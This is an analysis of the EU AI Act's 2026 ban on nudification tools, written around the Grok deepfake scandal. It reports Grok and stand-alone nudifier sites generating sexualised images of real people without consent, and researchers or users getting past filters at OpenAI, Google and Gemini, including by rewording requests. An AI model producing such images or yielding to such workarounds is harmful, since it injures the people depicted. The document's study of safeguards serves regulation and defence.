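The Commission conceded in March that the AI Act did not prohibit tools of this kind. The Act included a duty to label artificial images, but that duty did not yet apply when Grok's images spread. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up to €35M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, the day the ban began, to comply with it. A company that leaves out the labels now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

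Applying the labelling rules earlier would hardly have helped, because few people on X thought the pictures were real. The request usually appeared directly above the picture, which was posted by the account of a well-known chatbot. Virkkunen acknowledged the limits of labelling on 2 December, saying in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* that removing content afterwards, "or being transparent about it, is not nearly enough". In March, though, she had told MEPs that existing laws secured a degree of compliance.

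The AI Act's rules on systemic risks from general-purpose models looked more promising. In 2025, xAI signed the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice that explains how providers can comply with those rules. Seck and Maier note that the code treats non-consensual intimate material and CSAM as relevant risks for providers to consider. But providers must fully assess and mitigate only some of the risks they consider, and they have discretion over whether to include these two. A company could therefore consider the risk of nudification, decide that it was not one of the serious ones, and do nothing more.

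These rules also cover only models above a high threshold. Grok's main language model was probably large enough to be covered, but it is less clear whether the image model behind Grok Imagine was. The AI Office also could not fine anyone under these rules before August 2026, even though the duties had applied for a year by then.

### Would enforcement have been enough?

The case for enforcing existing law looks very different when the target is a stand-alone nudifier site and not X.

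| Law | X and Grok | A stand-alone nudifier site |
|---|---|---|
| DSA: removing illegal content | Applies to posts on X once X knows of them | Has little effect, because the site sends the picture privately to the customer |
| DSA: assessing systemic risks | Applies every year and before major new features | Does not apply, because the site is too small |
| GDPR | Applies; the Irish inquiry is open | Applies, but is hard to enforce on a company abroad |
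| Criminal law | Reaches users who post illegal images, and possibly the company | Reaches users in some cases, and rarely the operator |
| AI Act: labelling | Not yet applicable in January 2026 | Not yet applicable in January 2026 |
| AI Act: large models | Applies to Grok's largest models | Very unlikely to apply |

The argument is strong against X. The company has a European base and a large business to protect, and at least two sets of rules required it to consider this danger in advance. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, close to the AI Act's 7% for prohibited practices. If X had assessed Grok properly in 2025 and acted on the result, it would probably have blocked requests to undress people before December. Once governments objected, it blocked many of these requests within a few weeks.

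The Commission was already asking questions about Grok in September, and it could have demanded the missing assessment from X that autumn without any new law. The demand might not have worked in time, given how long these cases take, but the delay would have been a failure to enforce the DSA rather than a gap in it.

Even in X's case, some of the harm falls outside the DSA. The Commission's investigation concerns Grok's functions within X, but AI Forensics found the most explicit material on Grok's own website and app, and X may never display it. Under Vergnolle's argument about related systems, X might have to cover the website and app in its risk reports, but no decision has yet confirmed this. The GDPR applies to them more clearly. The ban adds a duty that applies wherever the provider offers the tool, so nobody first has to decide whether Grok's website and app count as part of X.

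The DSA's strictest duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and nudifier sites such as ClothOff are far below that threshold. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on a study of the ten leading nudifier sites by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation for Green MEPs. The ten sites together had just over six million visits from the EU in October 2026, out of more than 38 million worldwide. The number of users is lower still, because one person can visit many times. Most of these sites may not count as online platforms, because they deliver a file to a customer and do not publish it.

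The DSA can still be used indirectly, against the companies that lead people to nudifiers. On 2 December the Commission sent formal questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how such apps spread through their services and what the companies do to prevent it. App stores are often the main way people get these apps, according to the Commission, so removing them there could cut off many casual users, including schoolchildren. The Commission could have asked the same questions a year earlier, which supports Vergnolle's complaint. But putting pressure on these companies works less well against a website whose address teenagers share in a group chat, and it leaves the site free to operate.

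Data protection law comes closest to reaching the operator. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and in October 2025 Italy's regulator used it to order the company behind ClothOff to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Existing law could therefore be applied to these sites, but the order covered only Italy and was based on the handling of personal data. Regulators elsewhere in the EU would each have had to build a similar case against a company in the British Virgin Islands that had little reason to cooperate.

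For these sites, McNamara was largely right that the law had a gap. Existing law could punish some of their customers and make the sites harder to find, but no EU-wide rule made it unlawful to run one. The ban supplies that rule, but it does not remove the practical obstacle that the Italian regulator faced. On the afternoon of 2 December, nine of the ten sites were still online. The tenth, which was governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down. One day is far too short to judge the ban, but an operator who has ignored the GDPR for years is unlikely to close a site because of a new provision in the AI Act.

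## What the ban covers, and whether it reaches the images Grok made

The ban consists of two new points in Article 5 of the AI Act, (ba) on non-consensual intimate material and (bb) on child sexual abuse material, and two paragraphs, 1a and 1b, that limit them. Much of the meaning of these provisions depends on recitals 10 to 16, explanatory paragraphs at the front of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), especially recital 12, which is much longer than the ban itself.

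No article defines "intimate parts". McNamara said in May that the negotiators had drawn up a list of body parts, "but it is in the preamble", according to Eunews. Courts use the recitals in a preamble to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override an article.

The ban is not retroactive, so no authority can use it to fine xAI for the pictures Grok made in January 2026. The useful question is whether the ban would cover the same pictures if Grok made them today.

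### Intimate material of identifiable people

Point (ba) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material. The material must show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, and the person must not have consented.

"Realistic" describes how credibly the material presents someone's face, voice or body. Under recital 12, the material need not match the person's true appearance. A nudifier always invents the body, so without this clarification any operator could have argued that the picture did not really show the person. Material can be realistic even if its setting is absurd, but the ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

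Data protection law sets the test for whether a person is identifiable, and a recognisable face is enough. Point (ba) therefore excludes people the model has invented entirely, as Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had asked in April.

Recital 12 lists the genitals, anus and pubic area as intimate parts, along with buttocks and female breasts, nipples or areolae when these are exposed. It introduces the list with "notably", which suggests that the list may not be complete. Only female breasts count, so the ban covers a picture of a fully naked man but not a bare-chested one. Neither the articles nor the recitals define "sexually explicit activities" for adults.

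Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and the person must give it "for that generation or manipulation", so agreeing to one nude picture does not cover another. Julie Yukari did not give such consent by posting a photograph of herself in a red dress. A website also does not obtain consent by only asking the uploader to tick a box confirming that the person in the picture has agreed.

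### Child sexual abuse material

Point (bb) takes its definitions from Directive 2011/93/EU, which has one for material and one for live performances. The first covers depictions of a child (anyone under 18), or of someone who appears to be a child, in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct. It also covers depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes.

Consent plays no part in point (bb), and the child need not be identifiable or even exist. Recital 11 expressly mentions wholly synthetic material.

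The one exception is for cases where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The Directive requires countries to punish people who deal with such material "without right", which lets each country permit some conduct, such as a police officer's handling of evidence. Recital 13 gives two examples for AI. Authorities may generate such material to investigate crime, and testers may try to make a system produce it to check that the system complies with the ban.

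Both examples depend on national law, so a company may be allowed to test its image model in one member state but not in another. Recital 13 applies only to point (bb), and no similar passage covers testing that involves adult material. Testers can avoid that problem by using photographs of consenting people, as journalists did when they had Grok undress pictures of themselves.

### The conditions for companies

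Without paragraph 1a, points (ba) and (bb) would forbid almost every capable image model. Under that paragraph, a provider that places a system on the market or puts it into service breaks the law in only two situations.

In the first case, the system is intended to make the forbidden material. The AI Act defines intended purpose by what the provider communicates, including in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation, as the Future of Life Institute's annotated text shows. If a site advertises that it can undress any woman, that advertisement is therefore evidence that the ban covers it.

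The second situation concerns general tools such as Grok. The ban applies to them only if the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the provider built the system, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. "Reproducible" presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain twice. A user who downloads an open model and retrains it to remove its restrictions has probably made a significant modification, and the original developer would not be responsible for what the modified model produces.

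Euronews (2026) reported in May that the deal made developers of large models directly responsible if people used their systems to create non-consensual nudes. The final text is milder, since a provider with adequate safeguards does not break the law if someone bypasses them. "This is not a strict prohibition," Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares. Under Recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

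The ban can also cover free tools. The AI Act's definition of making a system available, quoted in the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's guide *Prohibited practices*, requires a commercial activity but not a payment. A nudifier that offers a few free pictures to attract customers is clearly covered, but a hobbyist who uploads a model with no commercial aim may not be.

xAI probably did not meet the first condition in January. It advertised nudity in spicy mode, but it did not present Grok as a tool for undressing real people against their will. The second condition fits much better. EPIC had warned of such images in August 2025, so they were foreseeable, and reporters kept obtaining nude pictures from the app and website in January, so they were reproducible. Nobody had to modify anything. Whether Grok would fail the test today depends on its present safeguards. Soares wrote in June that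 it was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women, which does not establish that they showed intimate parts.

xAI might also argue that it placed Grok on the European market long before the ban applied, and that "placing on the market" means only the first time. This is a weak defence. The AI Act's transitional rules give certain older systems extra time, but they do so without affecting Article 5.

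### The condition for deployers

A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of generating or manipulating the forbidden material, however well or badly the system is protected. An advertising agency can lawfully use a badly protected image tool for a holiday brochure, but it breaks the law if it gets round a well-protected tool's filters to make a fake nude.

Recital 12 also excludes accidental results. Jess Weatherbed of The Verge, who used Grok for work and got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for them, would not have broken the ban. The same condition protects X as a user of Grok, because X runs the @Grok account but hardly for the purpose of making nudes. A case would therefore have to rest on the provider's duties.

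### How the wording changed

The March 2026 drafts were simpler. Parliament's version left out audio. Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* (2026) and Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) both noted that only the Council's version mentioned child sexual abuse material.

Parliament probably did not propose a wider ban and then give it up in the negotiations. The summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* does describe Parliament's position as covering systems that depict intimate parts or sexual activity, "or that undresses that person", and a separate ground for undressing could have covered a clothed woman whom Grok put in a bikini. But the clause that Slaughter and May quote contains no such words, so the phrase is probably a loose paraphrase.

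By 30 April the two sides had a preliminary agreement on almost everything in the ban. A Council of the EU note preparing governments for the last trilogue lists only one open question about it, the definition of intimate parts. The draft recital still had alternatives in square brackets for whether a picture had to show the whole of an intimate part or just some of it, and for whether buttocks and breasts counted only when "fully exposed". The note does not record which side wanted which version.

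A week later they had settled on the present list, which Agence Europe reported in nearly the same words. The draft and the final text compare as follows:

| Subject | Draft of 30 April | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Buttocks and female breasts | "Fully exposed", in brackets | "Exposed" |
| Nipples and areolae | Not listed separately | Listed |
| Status of the list | "Namely", which suggests a complete list | "Notably", which suggests examples |
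| Wet or see-through clothing | Expressly included | Not mentioned |
| Retouching an existing nude | Excluded in a recital only | Excluded in an article, paragraph 1b |
| Satire | Named among permitted works if not realistic | Not mentioned |
| Testing for child sexual abuse material | In brackets | Permitted where national law allows |
| A deployer's accidental results | Not mentioned | Expressly excluded |

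Some of these changes widened the ban, and others narrowed it. Dropping "fully" made it easier to apply the ban to pictures that leave some fabric on the body. Dropping the sentence on transparent clothing removed the clearest statement that the ban can cover a picture even when the person is wearing something. Removing the protection for satire matters less than it may seem, because the draft never protected satire that realistically showed a real person's intimate parts.

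In the version that the ambassadors approved on 22 April, an article exempted retouching by limiting the adult ban to changes that increase nudity. The negotiators then removed this limit from the article because Parliament thought the recitals were enough, but the final law restored a similar rule as paragraph 1b. This helps companies, which can rely on an article more safely than on a recital.

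### Which pictures fall inside

Whether a company has broken the law depends on its system as a whole, so a single picture rarely decides a case. But the safeguards only have to prevent the material described in points (ba) and (bb), so the table below sorts pictures by whether they fall under those points. Unless stated otherwise, the people in the pictures are assumed to be real and recognisable, and not to have consented.

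| Picture | Inside the ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A woman put in an ordinary bikini | No | It reveals no intimate parts |
| A woman put in a string bikini that bares her buttocks | Probably | Exposed buttocks are on the list |
| A woman put in transparent clothing | Probably, if an intimate part is clearly visible | The picture shows the part, but the final text no longer mentions such clothing |
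| A woman made to appear naked | Yes | It shows intimate parts, even though the body is invented |
| A minor put in a bikini | Usually not | Swimwear alone does not meet either definition |
| A woman whose headscarf Grok removes | No | Hair is not an intimate part |
| A sexual cartoon of a real adult | No | It is not realistic |
| A nude of an adult who explicitly agreed to it | No | The person consented |
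| An existing nude with better lighting | No | The change exposes nothing more |
| A customer in a try-on app for swimwear | No | It reveals no intimate parts |

The line between the first two rows will be hard to draw. The first stranger who altered the student Maddie's picture put her in a bikini, and the second put her in a more revealing one. Under the final list, the ban could cover the second picture but not the first because of a few centimetres of cloth. Breasts raise a harder question. If any exposed part of a breast counted, it would be illegal to generate a picture of someone in an ordinary low-cut dress, which the negotiators cannot have intended. They listed nipples and areolae separately, and a court may well treat these as the practical limit.

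Pose matters as well as clothing. A person in a bikini may still appear to be taking part in sexually explicit activity. Because that phrase has no definition for adults, regulators will have to judge such pictures case by case.

The negotiators' removal of the April sentence on transparent clothing can be read in two ways. A company could argue that they no longer wanted to cover pictures of people in such clothing. A regulator could answer that the sentence was unnecessary, because a woman's nipples are already "exposed" if they are plainly visible through wet fabric. The regulator has the better argument, since recital 12 exempts partial nudity only where the picture does not reveal intimate parts. But "exposed" can also mean uncovered, and the April sentence would have settled which meaning applies.

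Sexualised clothing alone does not bring a picture of a child within the Directive. The picture must show sexually explicit conduct, which the Directive does not define, or the child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. The picture of two young girls in sexualised clothing that @Grok posted on 28 December, one of the main causes of the scandal, may therefore fall outside the Directive. The girls' pose could change that, and national law may be stricter. The Internet Watch Foundation judged some apparent Grok images of girls aged 11 to 13 to be criminal, but it applies British law, which forbids indecent photographs of children more broadly.

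Point (ba) has no age limit. If Grok made a recognisable 15-year-old appear naked, the picture would fall under point (ba) even if the company disputed that its purpose was primarily sexual. Recital 12's exclusion of cartoonish bodies concerns intimate material, so whether the ban covers drawings of children depends on the Directive and the national laws that implement it.

Paragraph 1b permits more than cosmetic changes. Recital 12 mentions changing the background as a harmless example, but changing the background of a woman's existing nude from her bedroom to her office may humiliate her badly without exposing any more of her body. The ban doesn't cover that edit. It would apply if the user also had the tool remove her remaining underwear or change what she appears to be doing.

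Face-swapping apps raise a more serious problem with paragraph 1b. An app that puts a colleague's face on an existing pornographic photograph does not increase the exposure of any body part in the original, so a literal reading might exempt one of the oldest kinds of deepfake. A court would probably reject that exemption, because paragraph 1b only excludes certain changes from "manipulation". Point (ba) also covers systems that generate intimate material, and the app has generated a nude of somebody who was not in the original picture.

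### The bikini gap

Many of the pictures of adults that @Grok posted around New Year showed women in bikinis or underwear, and the ban does not cover most such pictures. Seck and Maier had warned of this in March. In recital 12, the negotiators expressly excluded realistic pictures of partly naked people that reveal no intimate parts. Soares cited AI images of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie to show why the issue was topical, but even those would probably be lawful under the ban.

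None of the large studies recorded whether intimate parts were visible in Grok's images, so it is unknown how many the ban would have covered. This missing information matters less for Grok's website and app, which produced more explicit pictures.

Supporters of the ban can reply that it regulates systems, not individual pictures. If Grok can readily produce nudes of real people, xAI must fix it or withdraw it, and the easiest fixes, such as a filter that refuses to undress people in photographs, would also stop many bikini pictures. X announced on 14 January that it would block edits that put real people in bikinis, which goes further than the ban. But xAI could later allow bikinis again and still comply with both new points, as long as it reliably blocked nudity.

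Other laws may help the women in those pictures. Recital 16 leaves in place any national protections for their image, privacy and dignity, and the GDPR still applies. But most of these remedies require a woman to find the picture and bring a complaint, and the ban was meant to spare victims that work.

The negotiators also had a good reason not to ban bikini edits, since such a ban could have covered the try-on apps that recital 12 protects by name. A wider ban would also have been easier to challenge in court. Recital 14 justifies the present ban's limit on freedom of expression on the grounds that the ban is "closely tailored" to realistic pictures of identifiable people and to increases in nudity or explicitness.

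The consent rule that Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann proposed would have covered Yukari's bikini pictures and the removal of a headscarf, regardless of how much skin was visible. But it would also have covered brightening the faces of twelve guests in a birthday photograph. A narrower rule, limited to edits that remove a real person's clothes, might have avoided this and still allowed try-on apps, since their customers upload pictures of themselves. Nothing in the published drafts suggests that the negotiators considered this version.

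The ban covers Grok as a product more clearly than it covers the typical image that made Grok notorious. It is well suited to stopping the nudes Grok made in private, but its effect on the many public bikini images depends on how cautiously xAI sets its filters.

### Whether private users are banned too

Soares reported that the agreement would also bar users from intentionally creating such material without consent. The European Commission's announcement of 2 December similarly describes the ban as prohibiting the content itself, and a European Parliament press release refers to a ban on "AI-assisted creation of child sexual abuse material". These descriptions could easily give the impression that someone who asks Grok for a fake nude of a neighbour now breaks the AI Act.

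Under the articles, however, the man's use is not a prohibited practice, because he is not a deployer. Points (ba) and (bb) forbid "the use" of such systems without specifying who the user is, but paragraph 1a limits this to cases "where the deployer uses the system" for the forbidden purpose. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Article 2 separately exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when their activity is purely personal.

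The history of the text gives some support to the opposite view. Until late April, the draft's ban on use excluded conduct that the EU's criminal law directives already covered. The negotiators then deleted that exclusion, and recital 15 now restates that governments must not punish anyone twice for the same act. Those directives are aimed largely at individuals who make and share images, so the negotiators evidently expected some individuals to fall under both laws. But they may not have had private users in mind, because an individual who sells fake nudes acts professionally and may also commit a crime.

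Members of MrDeepFakes who made custom videos for payment would therefore have been deployers. So would an employee who made a fake nude of a rival firm's director as part of a business campaign. An X user who earns money from the attention such pictures attract is harder to classify, because the same post may be both a cruel joke and a source of income.

The hardest case is people who asked @Grok for pictures in public without being paid. Their activity was not professional, but it is debatable whether something done in front of millions of strangers is "personal". In its 2003 Lindqvist judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing other people's data on the open internet fell outside a similar exemption in data protection law. If the court likewise limited the AI Act's exemption to activity that is both personal and non-professional, some of these users would be deployers. However,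 the AI Act is mainly a law about products, and its definition of a deployer appears to contrast private people with organisations and professionals. These users are therefore more likely to fall outside the definition, but no court has yet decided.

None of this helps xAI, because a provider must take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and most of the misuse of Grok came from private users. But their exemption from the ban matters to victims. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and never shares it is probably outside both the ban and the offence in the 2024 Directive, so only a stricter national law would apply to him.

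The Commission may clarify some of these points before a court does. Its consultation on draft guidelines for the ban opened on 2 December and runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Such guidelines show how the Commission intends to apply the law, but they do not bind the Court of Justice.

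## What counts as adequate safeguards

Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and most photo editors are general image tools, and their makers do not sell them as nudifiers, so whether the ban applies to them depends largely on how well their safeguards work. On the eve of the ban, McNamara said "we are stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). That fairly describes the law's effect on sites that exist to undress people. General tools, however, can comply even if some forbidden pictures get through, and companies and regulators have to work out how many are too many.

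If a general chatbot fails the standard, the ban applies only to the part of the system that generates the forbidden material, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026). xAI could in principle switch off Grok's image tools and keep the rest.

### What the standard requires

Under paragraph 1a, which Jarovsky quotes, a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" must result from the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or "user-facing functionalities". A model trained on a lot of pornography is more likely to produce nude images of people than one trained on floor plans, and an app that can draw only floor plans needs no nudity filter. A menu option that advertises nudity makes such images even easier to foresee.

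"Reproducible" is harder to apply, because image generators work partly by chance and the same request gives a different picture each time. Suppose that a request produces a forbidden image once in 100 attempts. Somebody who makes it 100 times has this chance of getting at least one:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A user can ask again in seconds, so a regulator could reasonably call that outcome reproducible. A fault that appeared once in ten million attempts would be different, but the law sets no cut-off between the two.

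It also does not define a "significant technical modification". Rewording a request is clearly not one, and retraining a model probably is. Installing someone else's add-on is in between, because it may take a beginner only a few minutes and still change what the model can draw. The original provider may have to guard against such add-ons if "significant" refers to the effort, but probably doesn't if it refers to the effect on the model.

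Where these conditions apply, the provider must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, and must correct misuse that it observes or others report. Under Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation, safeguards should be reasonable for the specific system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material.

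A company therefore can't just copy its competitors' filters, since these may not work on its own product. It also can't keep a filter that works tolerably well if much better ones have become standard, so unchanged safeguards that pass in 2026 may fail in 2028.

The word "demonstrably" creates a problem for companies that don't measure what their tools produce. xAI could not give the Canadian investigators a breakdown for Grok's website and app, so it would struggle to show that it had sufficiently reduced anything there.

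The article's "reliably prevent" is in some tension with the recital's softer "sufficiently reduce". A court would probably use the recital to interpret "reliably", since nobody can build a perfect filter, but the article takes precedence. The recital also calls for this reduction "in each specific case". That more plausibly means each AI system than each request, because if it meant each request, one failure would break the law and "sufficiently reduce" would have no purpose.

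Providers must also plan for people who try to get round the safeguards, if the method is foreseeable and needs no significant modification. X and xAI blamed "adversarial users". That defence would be weak if the method was foreseeable, but stronger if the attack was new and difficult and the company then fixed the fault.

### The measures in recital 12

The recital gives examples of safeguards, none of them compulsory. The first that a company can apply is data cleaning, which means removing sexual pictures from the training data before it trains the model. A model trained on little nudity draws it badly. But software that sorts millions of pictures will miss some, and a model can combine things it learned separately, such as what children look like and what naked adults look like. If the company discovers the problem after training, it may have to train the model again.

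Refusal training gives a model many examples of forbidden requests, each paired with a refusal, until it declines similar ones. It works best on requests that resemble the examples, but people can phrase the same request in many ways. A model that has learned to refuse too broadly will also turn down a student who wants a nude in the style of Titian.

The recital does not explain "safe prompt design", which probably includes the standing instructions that a company adds to every user's request, and perhaps menus that replace free text. A try-on app that offers only the clothes in a shop's catalogue gives users little opportunity to ask for anything else. Menus wouldn't work for Grok, which people use because they can ask for whatever they like.

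Prompt guardrails are separate programs that screen a request before it reaches the image model. Köver cites OpenAI and Google, which block requests to show a person naked or in a sexual act, and notes that users can bypass these blocks. Guardrails fail partly because they check the wording of a request, while the request's effect may depend on the photograph that comes with it.

One content classifier can check the photograph that a user uploads, and another can check the finished image before the user sees it. Because the second check doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request, it is probably the most useful safeguard for a tool like Grok. It is more likely to misjudge images of partly exposed bodies and of people in their late teens, whose age even a human reviewer may get wrong. Classifiers also can't determine whether the person in the picture consented.

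Usage restrictions limit who can use a function, how often, or with what material. For example, Spicy mode originally excluded uploaded photographs. Limiting @Grok's image generation to subscribers was another restriction, but it did not stop users who were willing to pay.

Abuse detection looks for patterns in an account's behaviour. A user who has received twenty refusals in an hour is probably trying to misuse the tool. The company can suspend the account, though usually after a few attempts have succeeded, and the user can open another. For services that keep control of their tool through a website or platform, the recital also suggests tracking and reporting misuse, but only in compliance with EU privacy law, so a provider may not keep everyone's photographs just in case they are useful later.

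Finally, notice and action lets people report a picture or a fault so that the company can remove the picture or fix the fault. This works only if someone knows about the problem and the company responds. Maddie reported the images of her and heard nothing. If a colleague makes a fake nude of a woman in a private app and she never sees it, she cannot report it.

### How well the safeguards have worked

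Most of the evidence is about whole products, so it rarely shows which safeguard failed. Grok is the best-documented case. AI Forensics' figures for the public @Grok account improved greatly within two weeks in January. But reporters could still get sexualised images from Grok in February, and Soares found that the problem was still unsolved in June.

None of these findings measures how often Grok's safeguards fail. AI Forensics measured a share of all the images @Grok posted, which can fall because the filters work or because people stop asking. Reporters' tests show that the safeguards can fail but give little indication of how often. To judge Grok under the recital, a regulator would need to know how many forbidden requests users made and how many succeeded, and only xAI can collect both numbers.

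The Guardian tested four chatbots in the autumn with an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab on request. Gemini first declined, saying it could not alter a real person's appearance without consent, but complied when the request was reworded. Claude, which has no image editor, said it would not make such a change. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reported that the chatbots refused some requests to remove a dress.

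The ban sets roughly the same limit. But Gemini cited consent when it refused, even though the woman in the picture did not exist. A filter that can't distinguish a real person from an invented one will either block some harmless pictures or let through some harmful ones.

Safeguards have also failed at companies with stricter rules than xAI. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reports that in October, security researchers could fairly consistently get nude images from recent OpenAI and Google models. If a determined user can get past even the industry leaders' filters, a provider might match the state of the art and still not "sufficiently reduce" the risk.

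An earlier case shows what the duty to correct might involve. In June, Mindgard, a British AI security company, reported that it had got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and violent images. OpenAI investigated and added safeguards, but the researchers then said they had found ways around them (InternetUA, *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок*, 2026). The images did not necessarily show identifiable people, so the ban may not cover them. If it did, OpenAI's quick response would count in its favour, but it would have to investigate and correct the newly reported failures too.

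Stand-alone nudifiers have far worse safeguards. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes a test of ten such sites with a photorealistic picture of an invented person. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main safeguard seems to be a checkbox or pop-up where users confirm they have consent. A regulator probably does not need to assess the quality of these safeguards, because the sites advertise undressing.

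### A small failure rate at high volume

At the New Year peak, @Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, going by the estimate of 1.8 million in nine days. Suppose that users of a large service made the same number of requests a day for material that the ban does cover. The result would depend on what share of them the safeguards stopped:

| Share of forbidden requests stopped | Images that get through in a day | Images that get through in a year |
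|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2,000 | 730,000 |
| 99.9% | 200 | 73,000 |
| 99.99% | 20 | 7,300 |

The 200,000 figure is only an illustration. Many of Grok's images showed bikinis, which the ban mostly does not cover, and many people would give up if Grok kept refusing. But a user who finds a wording that works can reuse it and tell others, so failures tend to cluster.

Several layers of safeguards can stop far more forbidden requests than one. If a prompt guardrail, the model's refusals and an output classifier each miss 10% of forbidden requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). In practice their mistakes are often related. A request worded innocently enough to pass the guardrail may well get past the model's refusal training too, leaving only the classifier to block the output.

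A small app that blocks 99% of 1,000 forbidden requests a day would let through ten images, compared with 2,000 for the large service. The standard in Recital 12 is what is reasonable for the specific system, so regulators have good reason to expect more of a service with tens of millions of users.

### The missing threshold

The law sets no percentage. The final text is clearer than the drafts that Seck and Maier criticised, because it adds the list of measures and the reference to the state of the art. It still does not require companies to publish their test results or let outsiders check their safeguards.

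There are decent reasons not to set a numerical threshold. A threshold of 99% would mean little unless the law also specified which requests to test, and if it did, a company could pass by preparing only for those requests. The threshold would also become outdated as filters improved. Regulators in other fields often use standards such as "reasonable care", and courts gradually define what they require.

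Companies have to decide now whether to release their products, and the fines are large, so it would help them to know whether letting through one forbidden request in a thousand is acceptable. Regulators could test products with a standard set of requests that they keep secret and renew regularly. This could give companies a fairly clear target without fixing it in law for ten years.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, which complement its existing guidance on Article 5, may supply some of the missing detail. They are still open for comment, so companies have had to comply from the first day without a final version.

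### Proof of consent

Most general tools can avoid the question of consent by refusing to make nudes of real people at all. A service that wants to offer such pictures lawfully can't. Recital 12 says it should have means of "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" from the person shown. (Read literally, the sentence is about systems intended to make prohibited material, which would be illegal anyway. It presumably means tools for intimate pictures that people have agreed to.)

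A tick-box confirming consent is not an adequate safeguard. A stronger check might require the person in the photograph to appear live on camera, compare her face with the uploaded image, and have her approve the specific edit. Even this would not show that she consented freely, since a violent partner could be standing next to her.

The check also creates a new danger because it produces a record linking a person's face, and perhaps her legal name, to nude pictures. Sex workers, whom Seck and Maier had in mind, often work under another name, and a leak could expose them to their families, landlords or the police. They are also among the people most likely to use such a tool legitimately.

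One answer is for the service to check only that the person on camera is the person in the photograph, without establishing who they are. It could then delete the video and keep a confirmation. Together, these steps would reduce the risk considerably. However, the service must also be sure that the person is an adult, because consent is irrelevant when the picture shows a child. For anyone who looks young, this will often require an identity document or an outside age check. The service must then keep enough evidence to satisfy a regulator, but data protection law requires it to keep no more than it needs.

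The privacy objection is sound, but it applies to a fairly small group of services. Mainstream companies may decide the checks aren't worth the trouble and refuse all such pictures, which would protect sex workers' data but also deny them the tools.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, including its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Köver gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers and change. Two of the ten nudifiers that Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The label alone does not show which version they used or whether they had altered it.

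Few of the safeguards in recital 12 remain once someone else runs the model on their own computer. Data cleaning and refusal training still have an effect because they shape the model's parameters, although further training can undo them. Prompt guardrails and classifiers work only if the new user keeps them running. The original developer can't suspend the user's account, and fixing a fault in a new version doesn't change existing copies.

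According to Köver, the new rules take account of AlgorithmWatch's concern that unlimited liability would cripple independent research and favour the largest companies. Someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as a new system. This fits the AI Act's definition of a provider, at least where the person offers the altered tool under their own name, though the recital doesn't put it in those words. The recital does say that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the developer released the system, and it mentions open-source releases.

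For *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief from Agora Digitale Transformation, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 MEPs on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. Eight MEPs, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. "Gateway" sites had put links to a nudifier next to the biographies or portraits of 22 MEPs. The researchers asked for the rules to also cover these sites and the misuse of open-weight models.

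A gateway site may generate nothing itself, so a standard for the safeguards of AI systems barely covers it. With open models, the dispute is about how responsible developers should be for what other people do with their models. Someone who publishes a model that can generate nudes of real people without modification, and that has no safeguards, has a weak defence under the ban if the release is part of a commercial activity. It is much less clear how to treat a developer who adds good safeguards but knows from experience that users will remove them within days.

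Holding that developer liable might prevent some abuse, but the models people already have are good enough to make an ordinary nudifier. The law's approach of pursuing whoever turns the model into a service wastes less effort, but it fails when that person is anonymous or abroad, or when somebody alters a model at home and never offers it to anyone.

### Testing without committing a crime

A company must be able to show that its safeguards work, which normally means trying to break them. But a tester who gets the system to generate child sexual abuse material may be committing a crime, depending on the country.

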